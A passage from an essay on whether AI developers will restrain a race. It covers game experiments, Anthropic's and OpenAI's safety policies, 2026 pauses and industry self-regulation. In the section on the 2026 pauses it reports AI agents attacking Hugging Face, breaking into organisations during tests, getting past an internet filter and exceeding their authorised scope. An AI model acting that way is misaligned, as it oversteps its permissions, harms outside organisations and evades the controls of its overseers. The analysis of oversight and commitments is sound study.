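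Coexistence in Gray's sense would also have to include the public. If outsiders expect to lose 2,000 and gain nothing, their best move is to elect a government that shuts both firms down. This gives the firms a selfish reason to offer voters acceptable terms, but no such reason to offer anything to people in weaker countries or to future generations, who cannot threaten them.

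## Whether knowing of a shared catastrophe makes people cooperate

Experimenters can test some of game theory's predictions by paying people to play the games. Most of the relevant experiments simulate climate change, where a group also faces a loss that no member can prevent alone. They test the hope behind reframed self-interest, that people will do enough to avoid a catastrophe if they know they would lose from it.

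### A shared loss at three levels of risk

Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, put students in groups of six and gave each of them €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120 by the end, the players kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they risked losing all of it. A fair share was €20 each, and ten groups played at each level of risk:

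| Risk of loss if the group fails | Each player keeps, if all give €20 | Each player keeps on average, if nobody gives | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

At a 10% risk, players did better by giving nothing, so failure was the sensible outcome. This was because safety cost half of each player's money. If it had cost only 5%, a 10% risk would have been reason enough to pay.

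At a 90% risk, a player who expected the others to give their share would keep €20 by giving too, and €4 on average by giving nothing. Half the groups still failed, but they came close, so their members had not ignored the danger. A player may give €16 instead of €20 in the hope that another will cover the gap, and if several players do this, the group falls short.

People therefore responded to a larger risk to themselves, as predicted by the view that restraint already serves each developer's interest. But even the players facing a 90% risk, who had an unusually clear reason to cooperate, succeeded only half the time.

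### Not knowing where the danger begins

Unlike these students, who knew exactly how much money was enough, AI developers don't know at what level of capability a catastrophe becomes likely. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, the economists Barrett and Dannenberg studied how much this uncertainty matters. They had already found in 2012 that groups cooperated well when they knew the danger point but not the exact size of the loss, and that cooperation collapsed when they didn't know the danger point.

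In the game, each of ten players could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and up to ten more at €1. Each chip bought paid every player €0.05. If the group bought fewer chips than the danger point, each player lost €15. Players could first propose a group target and pledge an amount, neither of which was binding. They then bought chips in a single round.

If the danger point is exactly 150 chips, the players are in an assurance game. They can avoid the loss if each buys ten cheap chips and five expensive ones. If the others do so, the last player buys her final chip, because it costs €1 and she loses €15 without it. If she expects the others to buy so few that her chips cannot prevent the loss, she saves her money.

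If the danger point is instead equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra chip in that range lowers the risk by one percentage point. A player who buys one spends €1 to gain €0.20, of which €0.15 comes from the lower risk and €0.05 is the return that every chip pays. The ten players together gain €2, so they would all be better off if everyone bought more. The game is now a prisoner's dilemma, although the catastrophe is just as bad as before.

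| Danger point | What one more €1 chip is worth to its buyer | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| exactly 150 | €15.05, if it is the 150th | 80% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 40% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0% |

With these payoffs, an expensive chip is not worth its price if the range exceeds about 16 chips. In the experiment, cooperation broke down between ranges of 10 and 20 chips. Uncertainty about the size of the loss matters much less. If the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, the 150th chip would still be worth at least ten times its price.

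A developer faces a similar problem if each new model adds only a little to the risk of crossing an unknown danger point. The revenue from the next model may be worth more to the developer than its own share of that added risk. But a larger potential loss can offset greater uncertainty about the danger point. With €150 at stake instead of €15, buying the expensive chips would be worthwhile for any range up to about 158 chips. Someone who thinks AI could cause extinction can therefore argue that the loss is large enough to keep developers in an assurance game. That depends on how uncertain the danger point is, which nobody has measured for AI.

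### Warnings, promises and unequal players

Research could narrow the range while a race is under way. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested whether such a warning helps. They recruited 240 people at an Australian university for a game much like Milinski's. Each player had $40, and ten groups played under each set of conditions. A group that failed was certain to lose 90% of its remaining money. Players also exchanged non-binding proposals and pledges before the first and sixth rounds.

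When players knew that the danger point was $120, nine of the ten groups reached it. When it could be anywhere from $0 to $240, groups gave $101 on average and three of the ten reached $120. Some groups learned halfway through that the range was $84 to $156, which made little difference. Others learned that it was $108 to $132, and they gave $124 on average, with seven of the ten reaching $120. With so few groups, the difference between seven and three could be due to chance, but the increase in contributions after groups learned of the $108 to $132 range was statistically significant.

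Most of these better-informed groups still gave less than the $22 per player needed to eliminate the risk. A group that gave $124 still faced a one-in-three risk. The players also had no reason to distrust the warning, because it came from the experimenters, whereas in the models of warnings between labs it comes from a competitor that may want to slow its rivals down.

Groups that had no warning, and so did not know the danger point, gave $101. Hurlstone and colleagues calculate that self-interested players would have given only about $11 between them, while a group maximising its total expected earnings would have given about $107. The groups therefore gave almost as much as their common interest required, but they were still more likely than not to suffer the catastrophe. In the game by Barrett and Dannenberg, complete safety was best for the group even with the widest range of possible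 danger points, and the players fell far short of it.

The pledges may also have helped. Milinski's students could not exchange pledges, and half of their groups failed at a 90% risk. In the Australian experiment, one in ten of the groups that knew the danger point failed. The experiments differed in other ways, so pledges may not explain the whole gap. Hurlstone and colleagues report that in several earlier experiments, people gave about what they had pledged when they knew the danger point, and less when they didn't. This suggests that AI developers are more likely to keep voluntary promises when they know what level of safety is enough.

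Promises can also help when players have unequal amounts of money. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment in which a computer made three players give the maximum for three rounds while three others gave nothing, which left those three richer. When the players could not communicate, the richer three continued to give much less. When they could make pledges, the richer players offered to make up for what the others could not give, the poorer players believed them, and groups avoided catastrophe far more often. Without such an offer, poorer players can carry an unfair share of the burden. In *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, players started with between €20 and €60, and those with less gave a larger share of what they had.

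*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that messages between players improved results because cooperative players kept investing even when the group was falling behind. The messages had no effect on committed free riders. A coalition of developers might likewise do more to keep its willing members confident than to persuade the others.

### A race with a prize

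In the climate games, a careless player could save money but could not take a prize from a careful one. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) added such a prize in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited participants online and paired them as rival technology companies; 340 finished the experiment.

In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Each player earned 1 point if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the player who chose Unsafe earned 2.4 and the other earned 0.6. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. When the game ended, the player in front won 100 points, worth £2, or each player received half if they tied.

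A winner could still suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, a winner who chose Unsafe half the time under the 90% maximum had a 45% chance of a setback.

Participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum was 10%, and about 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that attitudes to risk in a separate gambling task would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction.

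The payoffs help explain why the higher maximum risk made so little difference. If two players choose Safe for nine rounds, the average length of a race, each earns 9 points plus half the prize, or 59 in total. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once and the other does not react, she finishes half a step ahead and earns 110.4. Her risk is under 7% when the maximum is 60% and 10% when it is 90%, so she can expect about 103 or 99 points, far more than the 59 she would earn by always choosing Safe.

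Participants' choices were more clearly linked to what their rivals had just done. The odds that a participant chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. The evidence that falling behind led participants to choose Unsafe is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe. But after a participant had chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, being behind was associated with a slightly lower estimated chance of choosing Unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for both patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they warn against treating the patterns as proof of cause and effect.

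The experiment also has no shared catastrophe. A setback harms only the winner, so one player's recklessness never destroys the other's earnings. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how competition affects caution than about whether fear of a common loss can outweigh the pressure to compete.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) repeats this race with language models as players and extends it to more than two companies. The models followed more extreme policies than the human participants did, so researchers cannot simply use models to predict how executives would behave.

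People also play technology executives in Intelligence Rising, a board game about the development of advanced AI. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), its designers found that the firms generally end up racing each other, and that they stress safety to governments but often neglect it internally. This is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment because the game has no comparison group and players may be acting out what they already believe about AI companies.

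### How far the results carry over

The participants in the Australian experiment were 24 years old on average and earned about $20. AI executives have their companies and perhaps their lives at stake, which could make them more careful. But they also stand to gain far more, and cooperation in these games depends on how large the loss is compared with what players must give up to avoid it.

Leading developers are few and can talk to each other, which should help them cooperate, judging by the experiments with pledges. They are also unequal, so they may need to negotiate how to share the burden fairly.

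A bigger difference is that the experimenters told every player the same risk, whereas AI executives such as Altman and Amodei have given very different estimates of the danger. In Milinski's game, a group can still succeed with a few sceptics. Suppose one of six players thinks the risk is only 10% and gives nothing, while the others correctly believe it is 90%. The other five can still reach the target by giving €24 each, and they keep €16 instead of an expected €4. With two sceptics, the remaining four have to give €30 each, which is still worthwhile. With three, the others would have to give everything they have.

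Careful AI developers may not be able to make up for a sceptic in this way. If the most reckless developer determines the risk, as in Polborn's model, extra caution by the others doesn't help. The climate games then overstate how well a group that disagrees about the danger would do, even if they understate the benefit of larger stakes.

### Findings that would favour each position

A closer test would have several players race for a prize, with every shortcut making a loss for all of them more likely. If players slowed down as the loss grew, without any agreement, that would support the view that restraint already serves each developer's interest. If they kept racing however large the loss became, that would support the view that each developer still does best to race.

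Experimenters could then let the players make pledges, with and without penalties for breaking them. If groups that had been racing became careful, this would support the case for agreements, especially if it also happened when nobody knew where the danger point was.

To test the claim that joint restraint serves the leading firms, experimenters would need to run a version of the game with no catastrophe. If the leading players voted for a slowdown just as readily in that version, their support would be poor evidence of danger. The cartel objection would be weaker if they supported a slowdown only when there was a catastrophe to prevent.

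To test whether self-interest is enough without a sense of justice, the game would need a late temptation, such as a secret chance to break the agreement and win outright. The critics would be right to expect trouble if most players took that chance and those who refused were mainly the ones who thought the terms fair. If rewarding inspectors also stopped the selfish players from cheating, the result would favour Kant's reply that good institutions can govern even devils. The experimenters could also add bystanders who share the loss but have no vote and no chance of the prize, to see whether players who cooperate with each other will give up anything to protect them.

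## Whether developers keep safety commitments that become costly

Frontier developers have made safety promises for years, and some of these have become expensive to keep. Their record is more direct evidence of how they behave than experiments in which students risk a few euros for an hour, but it is hard to interpret because many things changed at once.

### What stands behind a promise

Only reputation holds developers to most of these promises. A developer that breaks one may lose the trust of customers, staff and regulators, but few people could take it to court. In the two-firm example, a firm with no stake of its own gives up 34 by holding while its rival races, so it keeps an unconditional promise only if breaking it would damage its reputation by more than that. The firm could also announce a weaker promise and give its reasons. If it would lose 40 in trust by openly breaking the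 promise but only 10 by weakening it, it would weaken the promise rather than break it.

A company can also write a promise into its corporate charter, the legal document that sets out its purpose and powers. But the directors and shareholders whom the promise is meant to restrain can usually amend the charter together. (OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which contains its promise to assist a rival close to AGI, is a statement of principles, not a corporate charter.) Anthropic has gone further than most companies by creating a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company and can choose a majority of its board. However, a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

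A contract gives an outsider the right to enforce the promise. Suppose a firm agrees to pay a charity 40 if it races. Joining a race would gain the firm only 34, so it does not race, and the charity receives nothing. But the firm could offer the charity 20 to cancel the contract and then race, which would leave both better off. The contract therefore works only if the other party has strong enough reasons to refuse such an offer. A body that represented the public would have good reasons to refuse, since the second firm's decision to race adds 4,000 to outsiders' expected losses.

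A company must follow a law even if it no longer agrees with it. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as its framework under this law and as its public summary under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. However, the Californian law lets a developer withdraw a commitment by changing its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A $1 million fine is also small for a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, which takes in that much in less than half an hour.

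### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) by how dangerous they could be, and listed precautions for each level. Anthropic committed to pausing training or delaying releases whenever it could not yet take the precautions its models required. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement on the British government's proposals, describes the commitment to pause as perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

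The promise did not depend on competitors. According to a footnote, it would be unacceptable for Anthropic's models to pose a catastrophic risk even if other companies' models did. In an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe, the policy allowed that Anthropic might loosen its restrictions after consulting governments. But its board could also change the policy at any time after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so the promise rested on Anthropic's reputation from the beginning.

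The testing organisation METR helped develop the idea of such policies. Its *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) calls them a first step and predicts that voluntary commitments will not be enough to contain the risks. METR also suggested that a policy could let a developer continue if reckless rivals refused to slow down, provided the developer admitted that its own work was no longer safe.

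Anthropic did take the precautions that were not too costly. In May 2025, it activated its ASL-3 safeguards, which include automatic filters that stop its models from helping people make biological or chemical weapons. The company says that its Responsible Scaling Policy led it to build stronger safeguards, and that it could do so at a reasonable cost (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic made some of its safety requirements easier to meet. Anthropic (2026) admits that in 2024 it finished one round of tests three days late, and it then extended the interval between tests from three months to six. In March 2025, it dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May 2025, the month its ASL-3 safeguards took effect, it decided that ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Each change was small, and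 Anthropic gave reasons for each.

The large change came on 24 February 2026, with version 3.0. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call it the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do by itself from what the whole industry would have to do to keep the risk low, and declines to commit to the second list alone. Anthropic now promises to delay development in two situations:

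- **Anthropic is in the lead.** It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic then delays until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **Competitors are careful.** Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong case of this kind. Anthropic then delays until its own precautions are at least as good.

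Neither situation covers a careless competitor close behind, which is the main case in the game theory of racing. The two promises also don't apply when the evidence is unclear, and Anthropic expects to often lack the information to decide.

### Why Anthropic withdrew it

Anthropic's reason for withdrawing the promise, given in its new policy, closely resembles the argument that each developer still does best to race. The company says that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. It adds that "this situation has not yet arisen", which means it withdrew the promise before it had to choose between pausing and falling behind.

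In a post published the same day, Anthropic gave three further reasons. First, its tests had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial didn't show that the risk was high either. This left Anthropic with a weak case for asking others to act. Second, it said governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Third, it feared that no company could take the strictest precautions alone, and cited a report in which the research institute RAND called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Firstpost reports that Anthropic also mentioned "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

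The first two reasons explain why a pause might not have persuaded anyone else to stop. The third is a poor reason for dropping the promise, because a company that could not take the precautions could still have paused, as the original policy required. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi credits the company for its safeguards and for prompting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar policies, but concludes that the company is basically giving up on hard commitments.

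Version 3.0 also reverses the footnote about competitors. Anthropic may now justify going ahead partly by arguing that its models add little to the danger other companies already create. It must then publish an analysis of its competitors, and both the board and the trust must approve the decision. These are real checks, but if every developer argues this way, nobody accepts responsibility for some of the harm.

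Anthropic has since revised the policy four more times. Version 3.1, in April 2026, made explicit that the company remains free to pause in other circumstances. Later that month, version 3.2 gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from 8 July 2026, changed the threshold for AI that automates research. If AI progress would have slowed to half its usual pace but AI tools doubled it, Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed, because overall progress would be no faster than before. This is a defensible reading of a threshold meant to detect runaway acceleration. But in version 3.0 the same threshold defined a highly capable model, and both promises to delay apply only to such models, so Anthropic itself decides what would require it to pause.

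### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

The current version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has included an exception to its safety requirements since it was published in April 2025. The framework sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided it judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announces the change publicly, and keeps its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

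Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause when it appeared. The clause is a form of conditional restraint, since OpenAI keeps its safeguards until a rival starts racing, but it could lower safeguards across the whole industry. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10, and two companies with this clause both score 8. If a third releases a dangerous model with safeguards that score 3, both could drop to 4 and still be more protective than the third.

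The condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but it becomes easier to meet once a rival has created most of the danger. In the two-firm example, the second racer adds only four percentage points of risk, and OpenAI would decide for itself whether such an increase was meaningful. The duty to announce the change is more useful because it lets rivals and regulators see when OpenAI is relying on the clause.

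OpenAI also put off writing its framework's most demanding rules. It had no models at the Critical level in 2025 and expected to update the framework before it had one. In August 2026, it found that its model Astra might have reached that level in cyberattacks, and it began rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic had likewise left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined. Both companies wrote detailed rules for dangers that were close and relatively easy to guard against, but had few precise rules in place when the harder ones came near.

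Promises of resources are easier to check. In July 2023, OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team that would work out how to control superintelligence. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. That month, Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the company had never delivered the promised share. Computing power was scarce, so any chips the team used were unavailable for building or running products.

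### Promises made to governments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised governments they would publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies joined later. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks in March 2025, so about four in ten signatories had not published one. IBM and Mistral AI, for instance, were not on METR's list. Elon Musk's xAI met the deadline with a draft that applied only to future models. The company promised a final version within three months but took six.

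This is a poor result, since publishing a document takes little effort and a fixed deadline makes failure easy to see. The signatories also made a harder promise, not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds, so it can satisfy the wording by changing them.

The frameworks also vary in quality. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) compared the 12 documents with risk management in other dangerous industries and scored them between 8% and 35%.

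Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to allow outside testing of their models, research risks, and protect model weights, the files someone would need to steal a model. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored each company on public evidence that it had met these commitments.

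OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Good security is expensive, which may be part of the reason. But companies also have good reasons to keep security measures secret, and a company that protects its weights well without disclosing how would score zero. The study is therefore a better measure of what companies disclose than of what they do. It also cannot show whether a company would keep a promise under pressure, because most of the commitments did not require anyone to slow down.

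### The pauses of 2026

On 18 August 2026, a month after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* adds that OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold and admitted that it had not been monitoring the model that escaped. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the large run restarted on 28 August. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra six days later.

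Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during badly configured security tests. Anthropic said in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got past an internet filter and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run. The Press Trust of India reports that by 25 September OpenAI had also decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models. The Associated Press instead links this pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI set no end date and said it would resume when it was confident in its additional safeguards. A few days later, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report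 that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Anthropic's latest step came in November, when it delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

| Restraint | Length | What came before it at the same company |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning (August) | two weeks | the attack on Hugging Face |
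| Anthropic pauses riskier training environments (August) | several weeks | three break-ins during tests |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models (September) | no end date | an agent's escape past an internet filter |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | no new date | failed internal tests, after the incidents above |
| Anthropic delays its next model (November) | at least six weeks | no new incident cited as the reason |

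### What the restraint cost

OpenAI paused only some of its training, and for two weeks, which is about 4% of a year. Its new monitoring may reduce its training more. The Next Web reports that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power a training run needs, and that OpenAI now requires it for its most capable runs. If the supply of chips limits training, using 20 units of computing power on monitoring for every 100 on training takes up a sixth of the capacity for those runs, which over a year is equivalent to pausing them for about two months. If OpenAI still accepts that loss once the attack on Hugging Face is no longer news, that will be better evidence of a changed policy than a short pause.

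The September pause and the shelved release could be a much greater sacrifice, because neither had an end date. Not all rivals waited. 9to5Google reported that Google announced its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September. The August pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic overlapped, which made each a smaller sacrifice than it would have been alone. But each pause followed the company's own accidents, so the overlap is weak evidence that one company was matching the other.

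After a visible accident, even a company that cares only about profit has good reason to pause. Suppose a firm with no stake of its own estimates a 20% chance of another break-in if it carries on, and expects one to cost it 200 in lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation. The expected loss of 40 exceeds the 34 it gains by racing against a rival that also races, so it pauses until it has fixed the problem, even though it ignores the risk of a shared catastrophe.

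The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra looks more impressive, since companies can keep internal tests private and OpenAI gave up a planned release. But businesses don't want to buy an agent that exceeds its instructions, which is why David Sacks called restraint good business. OpenAI was also under close scrutiny by then. New York Assemblymember Alex Bores, quoted by Axios, pointed out that the company had meanwhile tried to weaken or defeat state proposals to require outside audits, which would have made such decisions depend less on its own judgement.

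Anthropic's November delay comes closest to being a costly pause that wasn't prompted by an accident, but the company's motives were mixed. Anthropic was asking for a law that would slow every frontier developer, and a small sacrifice made that request more credible. The six-week delay may also have set Anthropic back less than usual, because its strongest competitor had recently paused training and shelved a release.

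### Which positions the record favours

A pause after an accident gives outsiders little evidence about a company's motives. Suppose a company seems equally likely to count the shared loss as its own or to care only about profit. If the chance of a pause after a serious accident is 90% with the first motive and 85% with the second, seeing one raises the probability of the first motive from 50% to only 51%. If the chance of a costly pause without an accident is 40% with the first motive and 5% with the second, seeing one raises that probability from 50% to 89%. These percentages are invented, but any similar ones would give the same pattern.

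Anthropic's withdrawn promise is more informative than the pauses, because no accident forced the company to act. It counts against the strongest version of the view that restraint already serves each developer's interest, in which a developer would hold back even if a rival raced ahead. Anthropic would not commit to doing that, though few companies talk more about catastrophe. But the withdrawal is consistent with a weaker version, in which a developer holds back only if its rivals do.

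The two promises that replaced the old one are consistent with the case for agreements, since one of them depends on what competitors do. They are also consistent with the worry about a modus vivendi, because Anthropic promises to delay as the leader only while it believes it has a significant lead. There is less support here for the critics who expect secret cheating, because Anthropic changed its rules in public, followed the procedure it had announced, and published its reasons.

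In November, Anthropic combined a short delay with a request for rules that would bind its competitors. This gives some support to the view that joint restraint serves the leading firms. But a company that sincerely feared a race would do the same, so Anthropic's actions don't show whether it was motivated by self-interest or by that fear.

A future decision by Anthropic could be a better test. If the company declares that it has a highly capable model and a clear lead, its policy requires it to delay until it can make a strong case that the model is safe. A rival's progress during the delay would give Anthropic a reason to hurry, and its own chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy would normally decide whether to keep waiting.

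## Whether industry-run standards work without public enforcement

Industry-wide safety standards would give other companies a say in whether a developer has waited long enough, and by late 2026 AI developers were working on several sets of them. American nuclear operators, chemical makers and stockbrokers had all tried something similar decades earlier. Their records suggest that an industry can run good inspections, but that inspections change little unless a company has something to lose by failing them. In the two cases that worked best, much of that threat came from public law.

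### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident also hurt other utilities, because regulators imposed new rules on every plant and the public lost confidence in all of them. Before the end of the year, nuclear operators had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Joseph Rees's 1994 study of the Institute, *Hostages of Each Other*, takes its title from the operators' realisation that any one of them could ruin the rest.

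Every American nuclear utility joined the Institute, which sends a team to each plant every year or two, including experienced staff from other utilities. For about two weeks, the inspectors watch the operators work, question them and compare what they see with the best practice elsewhere. The Institute then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It keeps the ratings from the public but shares them with the utilities' chief executives at a closed annual meeting, where each learns how their own plants compare with everyone else's.

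The utilities also jointly own an insurer that covers damage to their plants and the cost of buying replacement electricity (separate from the liability scheme described earlier). The insurer requires its customers to belong to the Institute and considers their ratings when it sets premiums.

Joint insurance can make one plant answerable to the others. Suppose an accident would cost a plant's owner 100 and each of 50 other plants 10. A repair costs 3 and lowers the risk of an accident by one percentage point. The repair is worth 5 to the other plants combined but only 1 to the owner, who therefore skips it. If the joint insurer adds 2.5 to the owner's premium until the repair is made, skipping it costs the owner 3.5 in total, so the owner pays for the repair.

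The Institute relies on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency that can fine a utility or close its plant. Rees compares the Commission to a gorilla in the closet, and his account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows why the Institute needed it. The Institute's inspectors criticised the plant for years, but its managers did little. In 1987, the Commission learned that operators were sleeping on duty and shut the plant down. The Institute then sent the utility's board a scathing assessment of its management, which contributed to the departure of the two top executives soon afterwards.

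The average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and roughly one a year by the early 1990s. The Institute's contribution to this decline is hard to isolate because the Commission tightened its own rules over the same period and there were no non-members to compare with. Both bodies also missed serious damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining.

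The nuclear case is still the most encouraging one for AI, because the operators shared a risk. But most of them were regional monopolies in the 1980s, so a utility that closed a reactor for repairs did not lose customers to another utility and could often pass the cost on to them. An AI developer that delays a model can lose customers to competitors and cannot rely on passing on the cost.

### Chemical makers after Bhopal

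In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry responded with Responsible Care, a set of principles and management codes on matters such as pollution, worker safety and emergency planning. The industry's main trade association made participation a condition of membership. But in the programme's first decade, companies reported on their own progress, outsiders did not have to verify the reports, and the association did not expel companies that fell short.

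King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether plants owned by members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program improved faster than those of non-members. They followed about 3,600 plants belonging to some 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. For each plant, they added up the toxic chemicals it released, giving more weight to the more poisonous ones, and compared the total with what would be expected from a plant of that size in that line of business.

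King and Lenox studied Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, and found that members did not improve their environmental performance faster than non-members. Some estimates suggest they improved more slowly. Members also tended to be dirtier than similar companies before joining, so outsiders could learn little from membership about how clean a company was. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions, because poor performers can benefit from the programme's reputation without improving.

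In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimate that joining Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, raised a plant's toxic pollution by about 16%. But in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), they estimate that membership cut accidents by more than two thirds. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and kills its own workers, whereas most of the harm from routine pollution falls on the neighbours. That difference could explain the two results, though it may not be the only explanation. If the same pattern holds for AI, voluntary standards would probably do more about failures that embarrass a developer's own customers than about risks that fall mainly on strangers.

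All three studies rely on public data about plants' toxic releases. In 1986, Congress required plants to report these releases, whether or not they belonged to an industry association. Without that law, nobody could have compared members with non-members, and Responsible Care might have been considered a success.

### The law behind FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees American brokerage firms. It is a private body that charges its members fees, so it looks like self-regulation, and AI developers have taken it as their model. Most of its power comes from federal law:

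- A firm that wants to deal in securities with the public generally has to belong to it.
- It can demand documents and testimony from members, and can fine, suspend or expel them.
- The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves most of its rules and can change them.
- A member can appeal against a penalty to the SEC and then to a federal court.
- The SEC can punish FINRA itself for failing to enforce the rules.

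The threat of expulsion is firms' main reason to pay FINRA's fines. In 2011, in *Fiero v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court held that FINRA could not sue a former member to collect a fine.

In the two-firm example, a firm with no stake of its own gets 81 by breaking a joint pause and 49 by keeping it. If inspectors who catch a breach in time can take away the firm's licence, leaving it with nothing, the firm does better to keep the pause when the chance of being caught is at least 40%. If a decisive prize raises the payoff from a breach to 900, the inspectors would have to catch about 95% of breaches, and do so before the winner became too powerful to shut out. A professional body that could only issue a reprimand that lowered the firm's payoff by 5 would deter neither breach, however good its inspectors were.

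Legal power to enforce standards doesn't guarantee good results. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, found that 7% of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and about a third of those were repeat offenders. FINRA had the power to exclude many of these people but didn't always use it.

### What Ostrom's villages had that AI developers lack

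The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that manage a shared resource without much help from the state. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she describes the Swiss village of Törbel, where for centuries no family could graze more cows on the common pasture than it could feed through the winter. The official who caught a family with too many cows could keep half the fine. Ostrom compared such successes with failures and identified eight conditions that long-lasting arrangements tend to meet.

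| Ostrom's condition | Do AI developers meet it? |
|---|---|
| Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends | No. The developers have not settled what a "frontier" model is, and newcomers can enter |
| The rules suit local circumstances, and burdens match benefits | Unclear. Rules on withdrawing a model suit companies that keep their models private better than those that publish them |
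| Most people whom the rules affect can help change them | Only the leading developers can |
| Monitors are users themselves or answer to the users | Partly. Some companies are admitting outside evaluators |
| Penalties start small and grow with repeated breaches | No |
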